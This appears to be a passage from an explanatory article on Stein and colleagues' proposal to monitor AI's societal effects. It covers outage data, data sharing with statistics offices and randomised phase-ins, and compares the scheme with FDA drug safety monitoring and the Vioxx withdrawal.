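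They also suggest collecting data on how many minutes each month a model is unavailable, mainly to limit the harm from outages. The data would also help researchers who use outages as natural experiments. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to provide data, an approach that others could copy. Voluntary sharing is quicker to set up, but the companies that choose to share may not be typical.

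Linked data alone would not establish causes, because places with heavy chatbot use differ from others in many ways. Adding a randomised phase-in would make the proposal much stronger, because it would allow comparison between similar groups with and without access.

Stein and colleagues compare their proposal to drug safety monitoring. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines data on whole populations with reports from individual doctors, and can add a warning to a drug or remove it from the market. Stein and colleagues stress that monitoring works best when a report triggers a response set in advance. Monitoring can still be slow. The painkiller Vioxx was sold in the United States from 1999 until 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a placebo-controlled trial found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

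The effects of AI are harder to measure than those of a drug. A drug has normally gone through randomised trials before approval, so doctors know some of its effects from the start. Its formula then stays the same, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the chatbot's name. Prescriptions record who received a drug and at what dose, but no comparable record covers all the chatbots one person uses. A drug mostly affects the patient who takes it, while AI can harm a freelancer or a newspaper that never used it, and doctors would not know to report that harm.
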